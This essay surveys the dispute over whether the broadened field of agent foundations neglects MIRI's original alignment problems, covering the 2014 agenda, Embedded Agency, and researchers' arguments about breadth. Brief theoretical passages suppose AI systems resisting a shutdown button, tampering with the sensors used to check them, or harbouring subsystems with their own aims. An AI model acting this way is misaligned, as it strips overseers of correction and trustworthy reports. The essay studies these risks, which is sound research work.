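# The criticism that a broad agent foundations field neglects MIRI's original problems

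## The original problems and the wider use of the name

Agent foundations is a branch of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want from them. It studies agents in the abstract, including what it means for a system to hold beliefs and goals, to choose an action, or to build another system that will act on its behalf. The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers used it for a short list of mathematical problems. Since about 2023, many people have used it for a much larger area that includes learning theory, the physics of complex systems and ideas from biology. Some researchers worry that this larger area will displace work on the original problems. Others think that having more approaches makes it more likely that someone will finally make progress on them.

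### What MIRI asked

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) presents the list as a research agenda for systems smarter than people. Soares and Fallenstein started from a 2002 experiment in which two researchers used a genetic algorithm (a program that breeds and selects designs) to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Nobody would have predicted this from a simulated board that contained only the features that seemed relevant. They argued that if a simple search can do this, testing plus intuition is a poor basis for trusting a system that can out-think its testers, and that one would also want a formal account of what problem the system solves.

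Soares and Fallenstein took chess as their model for such an account. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but without the idea of the tree it is hard to explain why any practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent of Shannon's description for general intelligence before anyone built a generally intelligent machine.

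MIRI chose problems that researchers could start on immediately, that few people were studying, that bore specifically on alignment, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI. It left out program verification, though it considered the topic crucial, because an active community was already working on it. This matters for the later dispute because it shows that the agenda was closer to a list of work MIRI feared would go undone, and was never meant to cover all the theory that alignment needs. The agenda also ended with an appeal for serious work on alignment whether or not it followed MIRI's own path, so it is hard to read it as a claim that the subject belonged to MIRI alone.

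*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey that grew out of a 2018 series of posts, covers much the same ground and ties it together with the idea of embedded agency, which it explains by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees a screen, presses buttons, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy plays real life. She is part of the world she is trying to change, so she has no clean channel of inputs and outputs, is smaller than the thing she must model, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Theorists have a good mathematical picture of Alexei in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that weighs every computable environment, but nobody has a comparable picture of Emmy. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so it could not exist inside any of the worlds it considers.

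### The core problems

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things that already follow from what one knows. Soares and Fallenstein's example is a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, a contraption of ramps and levers that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone may know every part of the machine and still not know where the ball will come out, because working it out takes too long. Standard probability theory can't describe this person's uncertainty, because it assumes that anyone who knows the machine knows the result. Yet nearly all real reasoning involves logical uncertainty, including any AI's reasoning about the consequences of a plan or a piece of software. Trusting such a system would require knowing what good reasoning under logical uncertainty looks like. Part of the difficulty is that no one knew which properties such reasoning should have. By 2014 Hutter and colleagues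 had defined an attractive way to assign starting probabilities to mathematical sentences, and Sawin and Demski had proved that no computation could even approximate it.

Decision theory studies which action is right given one's beliefs and goals. The usual method is to imagine each available action, work out what would follow, and take the best. For an agent that understands its own workings, "what would follow" is hard to define, even in a choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. If the agent knows that it will take the five, it gives probability zero to taking the ten, so calculating the expected value of taking the ten requires dividing by zero.

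The problem is worse for an agent that reasons by formal proof. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that knows its own source code and searches for proofs about its payoffs. If it finds a proof that the five pays more than the ten, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Consider the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If there were a proof of this sentence, the agent would find it and take the five. The sentence would then be true, because the agent would get 5 and logic counts any "if" statement with a false premise as true. So a proof of the sentence would guarantee its truth. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. The proof therefore exists, and given enough time to search, the agent finds it and takes the five dollars.

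Demski and Garrabrant use the puzzle to expose a gap in the theory of choice at its simplest, not to predict that real machines will fall into this trap. The practical importance of the gap is clearer when others can predict or copy the agent. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program, each copy does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A copy that treats the other's move as fixed will defect, even though the two cannot make different moves. Soares and Fallenstein feared that such reasoning might be good enough to build a very powerful system and still lead that system to act badly.

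A card game shows how one problem leads to another. Alice draws a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. She loses nothing if she shows a low card. But if Bob knows she always shows low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar on every high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob can only answer one half, and she loses 25 cents each time. Updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai, handles this game well because it picks the policy that looked best before the draw. But it assumes that an earlier version of the agent could foresee every situation, which is impossible for an agent smaller than its world.

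That leads to the problem of world-models. A textbook Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of every way the world might be and updates the probability of each as evidence arrives. An embedded agent cannot store even one complete entry on that list, because the world contains the agent and much more. Its model can also change the world it describes. For example, no one can accurately map the final route of an unfinished road if the builders will read the map and deliberately build a different route.

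Much of the theory of ideal agents assumes realizability, which means that the true world has some weight on the reasoner's list of hypotheses. Some guarantees hold even when the truth is missing from the list. If the reasoner gives a predictor a starting weight of *w*, its total loss (measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened) exceeds that predictor's by at most log(1/*w*). Other guarantees fail, so the reasoner's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and it may be wrong about hidden causes.

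For alignment, the worry is about goals as much as predictions. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent told to produce diamond, defined as an arrangement of atoms. If the agent's best model of the world turns out to be quantum mechanics, in which atoms are no longer basic objects, it needs some way to identify the things it cares about in that model.

An agent is reflectively stable if it would keep its goals and ways of reasoning when able to rewrite itself or build a successor. An AI that designs a smarter successor can't check everything the successor will do in advance, since if it could, it would not need the successor. It must therefore trust the successor on general grounds, and the natural ones would be that the successor reasons as the designer does and that the designer reasons soundly. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem blocks this in formal logic, because a consistent system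 of ordinary strength cannot prove its own consistency, and so cannot prove that a successor using the same system is consistent. Soares and Fallenstein argue that if superintelligence comes about through self-modification, the outcome depends entirely on how well the earlier system reasoned about the changes. They grant that the obstacle may look like a quirk of formal logic, but reply that versions of it had already appeared in early probabilistic systems.

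Both documents also cover problems nearer to what most people picture as AI safety. Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people correct it. In a toy version, a machine should shut down when someone presses a button, and should neither press the button itself nor stop others from pressing it. Value learning is the problem of getting a system to acquire human values from examples. A machine trained on scenes of happy people might treat smiling animatronics as an acceptable substitute. Demski and Garrabrant added subsystem alignment, the danger that a powerful search produces a smaller searcher with aims of its own. They insist that all of these are facets of a single problem. If they are right, the core problems have no sharp boundary, and any count of who works "on the original problems" will be rough.

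### Who means what by the name

The name "agent foundations" narrowed in use before it widened. The 2014 agenda first circulated as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* and took its present title later. Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, a wiki page on MIRI's vocabulary, notes that the name at first covered the whole agenda, including corrigibility and value learning. MIRI then worked mostly on the problems of reliable reasoning and choice, and the page's compiler suspects that some people came to use the name for those alone.

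The clearest definition from inside MIRI is in a forum comment. In December 2020 MIRI announced that a separate research push, begun in 2017, had largely failed. Someone then posted a question on the forum LessWrong titled *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations*. A commenter who worked at MIRI replied that by "agent foundations" he meant either work on the 2014 agenda or work on the confusions in *Embedded Agency*, which he thought was mostly the same with subsystem alignment added. The asker credits this reply to "Rob", almost certainly Rob Bensinger, who handles communications at MIRI and whose posts, unless he says otherwise, give his own views and not necessarily MIRI's.

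Bensinger gave two reasons for the name. Someone, he thought possibly the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had found that it better conveyed the kind of research MIRI was doing. MIRI also wanted to distinguish the original agenda from another it had drawn up in 2016, on aligning advanced machine-learning systems. The name was therefore first meant to separate the agenda from MIRI's own work on machine learning, not from rival theories of agency. He added that "agency foundations" might have been better, since the aim was to understand how agency works and a first advanced AI should not be an agent in every sense.

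The asker had meant any research into how agency works, and changed the wording of the question to "understanding agency" to avoid the clash. Three years later, people were organising under the wider sense of the name. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* (Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott, 2023) used it for conceptual and formal work on the foundations of agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment, and explicitly included more than the older MIRI style. *Narrow* agent foundations is work aimed directly at MIRI's problems, while *broad* agent foundations is any conceptual or formal work on agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment, whatever its methods.

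### The newer traditions

Most of what the broad sense added already existed, and researchers had built it to answer other questions.

The physicist James Crutchfield pioneered computational mechanics, which studies how much of a process's past an observer must remember to predict its future as well as possible. It groups together all pasts that give the same odds for what comes next, and these groups are the states of the smallest model that predicts optimally. For a string of coin flips that never contains two heads in a row but is otherwise fair, two states are enough, because only the last flip matters.

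The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to understand how Bayesian learning behaves in models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings give the same function. Textbook formulas assume a single best setting and give a model with *d* parameters a complexity penalty of (*d*/2) log *n* on *n* data points. Watanabe showed that in these models a different number, often much smaller, replaces *d*/2 and depends on the geometry of the set of best settings. The theory concerns learning in general and does not include an account of goals or choice.

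The theory of learning agents studies what one can prove about an agent that has to learn its environment by acting in it. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, replaces the agent's single probability distribution with sets of distributions and picks the action with the best worst case. The agent can then have guarantees even when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world, which is the realizability problem from *Embedded Agency*. MIRI (2020) counted infra-Bayesianism among the most interesting research it had written up publicly that year, along with Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames. Infra-Bayesianism is therefore evidence against classing all learning theory as a newcomer to the field.

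Biology-inspired work studies how living things, and groups of them, come to behave as if they had goals. Its best-known theory, active inference, comes from neuroscience and treats perception and action as two ways for an organism to reduce the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses. *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024) covers active inference and "hierarchical agency", where agents are parts of a larger agent. Kulveit co-founded a research group on systems made up of both people and AIs. Ammann, of the 2023 dialogue, co-founded PIBBSS, an organisation that studies intelligent behaviour across biological and social systems. She describes it in The Cognitive Revolution's *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*.

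MIRI had started with idealised agents and tried to make them gradually more realistic. One answer to the 2020 forum question proposes the opposite approach of modelling a virus, then a cell, then a body, because biology offers plenty of data to test ideas on. A body's defences against cancer, for example, already deal with parts that pursue their own ends at the expense of the whole. This is recognisably subsystem alignment, though the approach's proponent admits that much of the resulting theory would not carry over to AI.

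### The dispute

MIRI no longer has a team for the problems it posed, as it announced in its June newsletter (MIRI, 2024), so those problems now depend much more on the people who work under the name "agent foundations", at the ILIAD conferences and elsewhere. Critics worry that most of these people bring a tool made for a different question and will keep working on that question. In the mild version of this criticism, *dilution*, the core problems get a smaller share of the field's people, money and attention. In the serious version, *displacement*, the wider scope causes less work to be done on them in absolute terms. The argument for breadth is that the core problems have lacked a workable approach more than they have lacked researchers, and that a theorem about neural networks or a model of a cell might supply a *foothold*, a partial result or method that makes checkable progress possible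 where there was none. Dilution follows almost automatically once newcomers work mostly on other things, but displacement requires that people who would otherwise have worked on logical uncertainty or decision theory went elsewhere, or never started, because of the wider scope.

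## What researchers have said for and against a wide scope

The complaint about breadth combines several claims, any of which could be true without the others. Besides dilution and displacement, there is the *relevance* claim that the imported work does not bear on the core problems, so even a brilliant result in computational mechanics would not help with logical uncertainty. The *framing* claim is that newcomers learn a different question under the same name and may never notice that the original one is still open.

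These claims need different evidence. A headcount over several years would be enough to show dilution. Showing displacement is much harder, because it requires estimating what would have happened if the field had stayed narrow. Checking relevance means comparing particular results with particular problems, and checking framing means finding out what newcomers think the field is for.

Bensinger raised the framing worry about the word "alignment" in an exchange included in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, which Nate Soares published in 2022 while running MIRI. The exchange was about a proposal from the alignment researchers Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman to sell alignment as a service for today's limited systems, such as image classifiers that ask for guidance when they are unsure, and upgrade it over time. Bensinger objected that making a classifier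 cautious and making a superhuman system safe are different problems, like building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. He thought that using "alignment" for both would distract people from the harder problem and give them a false sense of progress on it. The same argument applied to "agent foundations" is exactly the framing worry, but Bensinger didn't apply it to that term. Gorman answered that nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, so researchers have to scale the problem down to something they can study now.

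A commenter on *We are confused about agency*, an essay by the agent foundations researcher Cole Wyeth, wrote that he had searched several diverse areas for anything useful and had "largely come up empty". He added that if lots of other people did the same, one could be fairly confident that the necessary understanding doesn't exist yet. This was one person's search, and he did not list the areas or explain what would have counted as useful.

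Claims of dilution are common, but they are about alignment research as a whole, not the breadth of agent foundations. Soares made one in 2022 and John Wentworth made another in 2024. The claim of displacement has even less support, since none of the researchers in this debate names a person or project that gave up logical uncertainty or decision theory because the field had widened.

### The 2023 case for breadth

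Ammann, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel made the fullest case for breadth in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*. They agreed at the outset to discuss how to strengthen the work, not whether it was worth doing. Partway through, MacDermott noticed that all three wanted a broad range of specific bets and suggested they treat that as agreed. Their reasons are useful, but nobody in the conversation challenged them.

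MacDermott argued that most accounts of how AI could go badly wrong involve agents pursuing goals that people don't want them to pursue, and that existing formal theories of agency don't help much with this. He thought better theories were feasible, mainly because so few person-hours had gone into looking for them, though he expected this to be the controversial step in his argument. He also said that agency seems like the sort of thing that should have a nice mathematical theory, and that nobody had gathered much evidence that it doesn't. He therefore wanted many people with different expertise to think about the problem, in the hope that a small fraction would discover something fundamental.

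Ammann argued that every scientific approach abstracts away a great deal of detail, and that with something as messy as agency, nobody knows in advance which details can safely be left out. Approaches that leave out different things can be used to check one another, which she called triangulation. She wanted variety in methods, bodies of knowledge and underlying assumptions, together with "relative narrowness in terms of the leading questions". She said triangulation only works when the approaches are brought into contact, so someone has to create and maintain places for that. If nobody does, a broad field is just several narrow ones that share a name, which is close to what the critics fear.

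Gietelink Oldenziel thought that much scientific progress comes from what he called pockets of deep expertise, small groups that build up very specific knowledge over a long time and are hard for outsiders to judge. A group may have solved three parts of a problem but still be unable to answer its original question because it is stuck on the fourth. He guessed that 90–95% of academic science and engineering is predictably irrelevant or otherwise bad, but that some pockets are valuable. He concluded that alignment researchers should bet on a broad range of highly specific projects, as a venture capitalist would.

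If supporters of breadth already expect most imported work to be useless, an example of a useless import is weak evidence against their view. A critic would need to argue that the useful remainder is too small to justify the resources spent on the rest, or that nobody can recognise it. Gietelink Oldenziel's own account partly supports the second argument, since he also warned of many false prophets among those who claim deep expertise.

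The three had other worries. Ammann had seen people become absorbed in the puzzles of agency with no way of connecting them to AI risk. Gietelink Oldenziel had seen researchers use "alignment" as a buzzword for whatever pet topic they already had, and thought this almost as harmful as leaving to make AI more capable. He wanted recruits who cared about alignment, believed it needed theory, and accepted that large language models had arrived.

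MacDermott proposed a scheme called Reverse MATS, after a programme in which senior alignment researchers mentor newcomers. The scheme would send a junior person who knew the alignment literature to assist an established scientist in a field such as complexity science or information theory, and the two would look for a connection between that field and alignment. The junior person would be there partly to stop the expert from building a whole research programme on a mistake. A busy expert could assume, for example, that a trained system will want whatever its training rewarded, which any regular reader of alignment forums would question at once. MacDermott also wondered whether agency was the wrong topic to give these experts. He suggested showing them the basic problems of alignment and letting them decide whether studying agency was a good way to approach those problems.

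Gietelink Oldenziel said that ideas win over academics and money doesn't. Researchers have to believe that a problem is tractable, that it is interesting and, most importantly, that the specific methods they already have would work on it. This is sensible recruiting advice, but following it could lead a field to study whatever its recruits' tools can handle, because the pitch works best for problems that suit those tools. Ammann's narrow set of leading questions is supposed to prevent this, but the dialogue does not specify the questions or who would turn away work that fails to address them.

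Gietelink Oldenziel also asked whether the name "Agent Foundations" was cursed when used in the broad sense, and he mentioned some alternatives he had heard, including "mathematical alignment" and "agent mechanics". The participants did not choose one. A new name for the broad field would have addressed much of the worry about framing, because the old name could have kept referring to the original problems.

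### Replies to the dialogue

Some readers thought the three had worried too much about relevance. One commenter disagreed with Ammann's warning and wanted more people, at the margin, to simply puzzle about agency and fewer to start from an alignment goal and work backwards. If nobody yet knows what the basic concepts are, the commenter argued, focusing on particular alignment problems will push everyone's thinking in the same direction and hide surprising facts about agency. The commenter cited Shannon, Darwin and Faraday, whose open-ended exploration laid the groundwork for their later theories. This is a fair point about how discoveries happen, but three famous successes are weak evidence of how often such exploration fails.

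Another commenter on the dialogue compared agent foundations to climate science. Most climate scientists probably entered the field to reduce the harm from climate change, but their daily work is to understand the climate as a physical system, and it would be odd for a climate journal to reject papers that had no clear use in reducing that harm. Similarly, the commenter argued, concern about alignment explains why agent foundations exists and why researchers choose particular problems, but while working on those problems they should just try to understand agents. The commenter's core questions were how having goals works, how stable goals are, how easily they could be redirected, and whether a system could optimise strongly within limits. The commenter thought questions about what humans value belong to a different field.

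This view is more permissive than MIRI about method, since nothing in the comparison favours logic and decision theory over biology, but it is stricter about subject matter, because it excludes value learning, which the 2014 agenda included. So even for someone who wants a disciplined field, the core of agent foundations may differ from MIRI's original problems.

A third commenter preferred to compare agent foundations to non-Euclidean geometry, saying that it studies a strange alternate world, where agents know their own source code and perfect predictors exist, and that this illuminates decisions in ours. The commenter was unsure whether the work should be tied to AI risk. One person replied that all modelling starts with idealisation, as mechanics starts with frictionless surfaces, and that the present degree of idealisation only reflects how immature the mathematics is. Another denied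 that such assumptions define the field and said that finding theories without them is a major goal. These commenters like the original problems but disagree about whether the problems describe our world.

### Wentworth's selection model

Wentworth's essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) gives the most detailed account of how a field drifts away from its hard problems. Wentworth, an alignment researcher known for his work on how minds form concepts, accuses most of his colleagues of "streetlighting", a term from the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He assumes, without arguing for it, that most alignment research is like this, and tries to explain how it happened.

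Wentworth's model starts with two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished similar computer science degrees. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob spends a few months on debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she has no traction on it, and moves into governance research. If she had stayed, she might have burned out, or her funders might have noticed that she had no results and stopped paying her. Bob has some modest but tangible results, so he continues and keeps his funding. Funders can easily see that he is producing something, even though it is very hard to measure how much his work helps humanity survive. When this happens across a field, most people end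 up on the easy problems. Wentworth says this would happen whether or not the easy problems were the right ones.

Wentworth adds a second mechanism because he doesn't think selection explains everything. Carol also starts on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors that people rely on to check it, and briefly wonders whether one could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all. In his view, this is the first time she has thought about the real problem. She sees nowhere to start, flinches, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards, she may justify this by saying that the full problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, or that her work will help with near-term AIs that can then solve the harder version. Most often she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

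Wentworth's point also applies easily to agent foundations, though he did not write it about that field. Someone who arrives with a working theory of learning or prediction can often get a result in months, while someone who starts on decision theory for embedded agents may have no results for years. If both depend on short grants, the first is more likely to still be in the field in five years. So dilution could happen even if nobody argued for it or wanted it.

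Displacement does not follow in the same way. Alice leaves because she is stuck, and she would have been just as stuck without Bob. He harms her only if they are competing for the same grant or job. Carol is a better example for the critics, because she needs an easier problem to retreat to and colleagues who will approve of the retreat, and a wide field has plenty of both. But Carol is hypothetical, and Wentworth does not count how many real researchers are like her.

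His remedy also makes the model harder to use as an argument against breadth. He thinks people stop flinching when they can see a way into the problem, and that physicists are the most likely to see one. He gives the ILIAD attendees as an example, saying that most of them did not seem likely to flinch and many were making progress. He blames the shortage of such people on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which bring in fairly typical science undergraduates when the work requires roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. He wants the new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing alignment field, with its own venues.

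Wentworth's essay, which gives the best explanation of how neglect could happen, treats ILIAD, a gathering of the broad field, as an exception. However, this is only Wentworth's impression of the attendees, and the essay's "core hard problems" are not MIRI's list. A physicist might make progress on how an AI's concepts correspond to the world without making any on how an agent should reason about copies of itself. The ILIAD attendees could therefore do well by Wentworth's standard and still not work on the problems MIRI posed.

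### Soares on the hard parts

Soares's 2022 essay has a more explicit test of relevance. He cares most about what he calls the sharp left turn, when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but whatever had kept it aligned does not. He asks whether each research plan, if it succeeded on its own terms, would help anyone keep such a system directed at a goal of their choosing. He thinks a plan to train truthful AIs fails this test because it doesn't explain why truthfulness would survive the turn any better than other trained properties. He says that being able to build a machine that reliably maximises diamond would be an enormous advance, and that "truth" is a harder target than "diamond".

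Soares counts roughly three MIRI-supported approaches that address some part of the problem, including the work of Kosoy and Garrabrant, and one from elsewhere, or two if sufficiently ambitious attempts to read an AI's internal workings are included. He thinks about two more might make things slightly safer if someone else solved the main problem, and at least nine either assume the problem away or try to avoid it. He says he has probably misunderstood some of these plans, and most of the essay's conversations are with imaginary versions of their proponents, so the tally is best read as one well-informed person's opinion.

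The approach from elsewhere is Wentworth's own work on natural abstractions, the hypothesis that the structure of the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so that people could learn to recognise an alien mind's concepts. Soares doubts the hypothesis and doesn't expect the work to succeed, but he still encourages it because success would solve a big part of the problem. He cares about the question a project addresses, wherever its methods come from.

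Soares's views give little support to the case against breadth itself. He estimated that at the pace of the previous decade, research like Kosoy's and Garrabrant's would take a century to produce enough understanding to align a mind. But he thought this might change with fifty people making such attempts instead of three to six, and he would start to think the odds were favourable with a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas of this kind. This is close to Ammann's combination of wide methods and narrow questions, except that Soares names the question and finds that most existing work doesn't address it. He also says that MIRI funded, or offered to fund, nearly everyone he saw doing new work that did address it. If so, other approaches had not taken the money these people needed in 2022, and the field lacked people with such ideas.

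Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had helped to develop the truthful AI proposal, defended it in a comment. He said that it was never an attempt at the hard part, but that truthfulness might put society in a better position to deal with alignment later, and that it might attract talented people who would not otherwise think about alignment. More fundamentally, he could not see the hard part clearly, and feared that a premature attack on it would produce work he would later think completely missed the point. He compared his approach to the "rising sea" of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who preferred to build up general theory around a problem until it became easy to solve.

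This is a better defence of broad agent foundations than most of what its supporters have written, because it explains why someone who takes the core problems seriously might choose to work on something else. Its obvious weakness, which Cotton-Barratt admits, is that he may never solve the core problems this way. From the outside, the approach also looks a lot like drifting away from them. He suggests that many more people spend a little time trying to understand the central problems, even if they then give up and return to things they can make progress on. That would at least reduce the framing problem.

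Another commenter on Soares's essay was baffled that almost nobody discussed an agent he had constructed. He said he could prove that, with one parameter set high enough, the agent would not try to kill everyone and would still eventually match human intelligence. The proof assumes realizability, and the agent is currently intractable and might need an enormously long training period. The commenter called these "computer science problems, not philosophy problems". Demski and Garrabrant, however, think that how agents can do without realizability is one of the main things an account of embedded agents has to explain. They therefore study what the commenter treats as a remaining technicality, and calling either problem "core" presupposes a view of what a theory of agency should look like.

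### Whether agency has one theory

Wyeth criticizes the phrase "we are confused about agency", which he says people influenced by MIRI now use to signal membership in the group. The phrase implies that nobody has the right concepts. He thinks this is an exaggeration, since statistics, economics, game theory, learning theory and other fields already have a large literature on agency with many powerful ideas in common. He is also about 65% confident that the phrase is the wrong description.

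Wyeth compares agency to life. Biology has some underlying principles, such as evolution, and most living things share some features, such as DNA. Thermodynamics sets limits on all of them. But organisms work through a great variety of mechanisms, some much harder to understand than others. He expects agency to be similar. He thinks the theory of maximising expected utility (choosing the action with the best probability-weighted outcome) works well for ideal agents, but he doesn't expect an equally clean theory for agents with limited time and memory. There may just be different theories for different aspects of agency.

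One replier said this misread the phrase, which meant that the current paradigm, expected utility maximisation, has anomalies that point to a much better one, as puzzles about space and time did before Einstein. On this view, researchers should concentrate on the clearest anomalies rather than on whichever confusions seem most useful. Wyeth answered that AI safety is fundamentally an engineering problem, closer to landing on the moon than to inventing relativity. Another replier said current knowledge was at about the level of the rocket equation, and that far more science than engineering remained. This replier also argued that a proper theory of limited agents should become the theory of ideal agents as the limits are removed. Wyeth agreed that it should, if it exists, but said this was no reason to think it does. The two ended by recognising that they had different priors, and neither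 had offered evidence that should move the other very far.

A commenter objected that someone could have said the same reassuring things about biology before Darwin, when naturalists had a great deal of information but didn't know what they were missing. Even a biologist in 1900 lacked several fundamental ideas, including the networks through which genes regulate each other. Wyeth suspected that the understanding of agency today is more formal and more unified than biology was in 1800, but said he didn't know enough of the history to be sure. The objection is hard to answer because people who lack a concept usually can't tell that they lack it. For the same reason, it would apply to almost any science at any time, so it can't show that the study of agency in particular is missing a fundamental idea.

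"Core" means quite different things under these positions. If there is a better paradigm to be found, the core problems are the places where the present one breaks down, such as the five-and-ten puzzle or an agent that cannot model the whole world. Other traditions then matter only as far as they bear on those breakdowns, and losing people to them sets the work back. One commenter proposed that a core theory would cover the elements that a mind converges to over time, that determine its ultimate effects, and that survive when it modifies itself. The last property is very close to reflective stability. He guessed, with numbers he admitted were made up, that a quarter of this theory would be about alignment and that half of alignment would fall within it.

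If agency has many facets, the field may have no core to neglect. Wyeth pointed out that a theory of agents tends to expand to cover everything, because agents themselves invent theories. If the core includes Bayesian probability, it is not obvious why it should include only the rule for updating beliefs and not the rest of statistics. He thought people usually assume, without saying so, that the core is whatever one needs to build an agent that improves itself. He suspected that people could build such an agent with very little theory by continuing with current machine learning, and that even a theoretically justified agent might become opaque as it ran. In his view, safety requires researchers to stop being confused about one specific agent that people intend to build.

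Wyeth wants researchers to pick out the particular confusions that matter for safety, such as how people could read an AI's knowledge and what it means for a system to reliably accept correction. His view therefore doesn't justify all work labeled agent foundations, though he says most established agendas already do something like this. He makes an exception for Kosoy and Appel, who seem to him to be attacking confusion about agency directly, and thinks they should continue because they are very good at it. On his view, the dilution charge is much weaker, because it assumes that one list of problems has special status. The relevance charge still applies, but the standard is what safety needs, and MIRI's 2014 agenda is one attempt to meet it.

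### Doubts about the original problems

MIRI's problems are largely about how an agent ought to reason or choose, with the connection to actual machines left to later work. Some people think this approach was a mistake from the start. If they are right, a field that neglected those problems would be correcting an error.

The argument was most intense in responses to *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, a 2025 essay by Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations. Altair wrote that he could not think of an experiment relevant to his work. He expects agency to be like computation, whose theory does not depend on what a computer is made of. Turing did not need experiments to work out what is computable, and Altair thinks researchers already have enough experience of agents to get started but do not yet understand that experience.

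One commenter replied that this is backwards, because people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the much larger amount that never did. In the commenter's view, computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that formalises well, and the most important question about real systems is in which respects they behave like agents at all. Humans and current AI models both behave like agents in some ways and not in others, so the commenter argued that a theory that covers neither is unlikely to be right about the first dangerous AI. The commenter also complained that the basic models predate modern deep learning and have hardly changed in response to it.

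Altair answered that he did not yet have a theory making strong claims, so there was nothing to test. He had been working for a little over three years, would not be surprised to need several more, and intended to apply the result when he had one. Another commenter listed ideas that came largely from thinking, including Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, Einstein's account of simultaneity and Turing machines. The critic replied that the successful ideas lasted because scientists then tested them hard and threw out the mistaken ones. Both sides accept that a test must come eventually, but they disagree about how long anyone should work without one.

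There has been at least one small test. A commenter on Altair's essay had expected, based on theoretical ideas about ideal prediction, that language models would predict data from a mixture of all computable patterns reasonably well without special training. He reported that they apparently do, though he called the connection to the theory very loose. The result concerns learning more than choice, so it offers little support for the decision theory that the critic was attacking.

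One commenter raised a more moderate doubt, that agency might resemble complex systems more than computation. Researchers who study complex systems can prove some general results but must simulate or observe much of the behaviour. The commenter's example was Kleiber's law, a regularity in how animals' energy use grows with their size. Biologists observed it first, and Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived it from the properties of the networks that carry resources around a body. If agency is like that, work on living systems would supply some of the facts that a theory has to explain, and MIRI's method of starting with an ideal agent and adding limitations could miss them.

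The replier who rejects expected utility maximisation has a different objection to the original problems. He accepts that they are normative but thinks they start from the wrong norm. Much of the 2014 agenda is about how an agent that can't meet the Bayesian ideal should approximate or extend it. If that ideal has to be abandoned, some of those questions are badly posed, even though the anomalies that prompted them were real clues.

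The long critical comment had quoted Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was once sceptical of what he called realism about rationality, roughly the belief that intelligence and rational choice have a simple underlying theory. A commenter who is evidently Ngo replied that he had changed his position dramatically and now held something very close to the view he had criticised. He thought that even sociology and ethics should be treated much more like physics. He hoped to find deep general principles in a field wider than anything at ILIAD. In the same comment he endorsed another reader's description of this field as a rich "thinking-studies" that already includes Turing on computation, Darwin on evolution and Wittgenstein on language, though he preferred to call it the study of intelligent agency and would add game theory as a central example.

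## What conferences, courses and funding show

Work on the core problems mostly shrank before the wider field appeared, which is evidence against the claim that the wider field displaced it.

### When MIRI withdrew

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to engineering-heavy alignment research, which it later judged to have largely failed, and kept agent foundations as a secondary effort. According to its status update from late 2024 (MIRI, 2024), it first cut back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023. It announced the new strategy in January 2024. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it would still support some technical research, but communication and policy now came first. It had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more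 hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI's June newsletter (MIRI, 2024), Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had come to doubt that such work would produce significant results in the time available. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus, or making it an independent group that raised its own earmarked money and used MIRI only as its legal and financial host, but decided against both. In the comments on the newsletter, a MIRI employee, almost certainly Bensinger, wrote that the leadership did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he still thought it was good that the work existed.

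These doubts were about speed. In 2022 Soares had guessed that research of this kind would take a century at its current pace. In autumn 2023 MIRI asked most of its researchers how long AI would take to reach general human-level ability, and their median answer was nine years.

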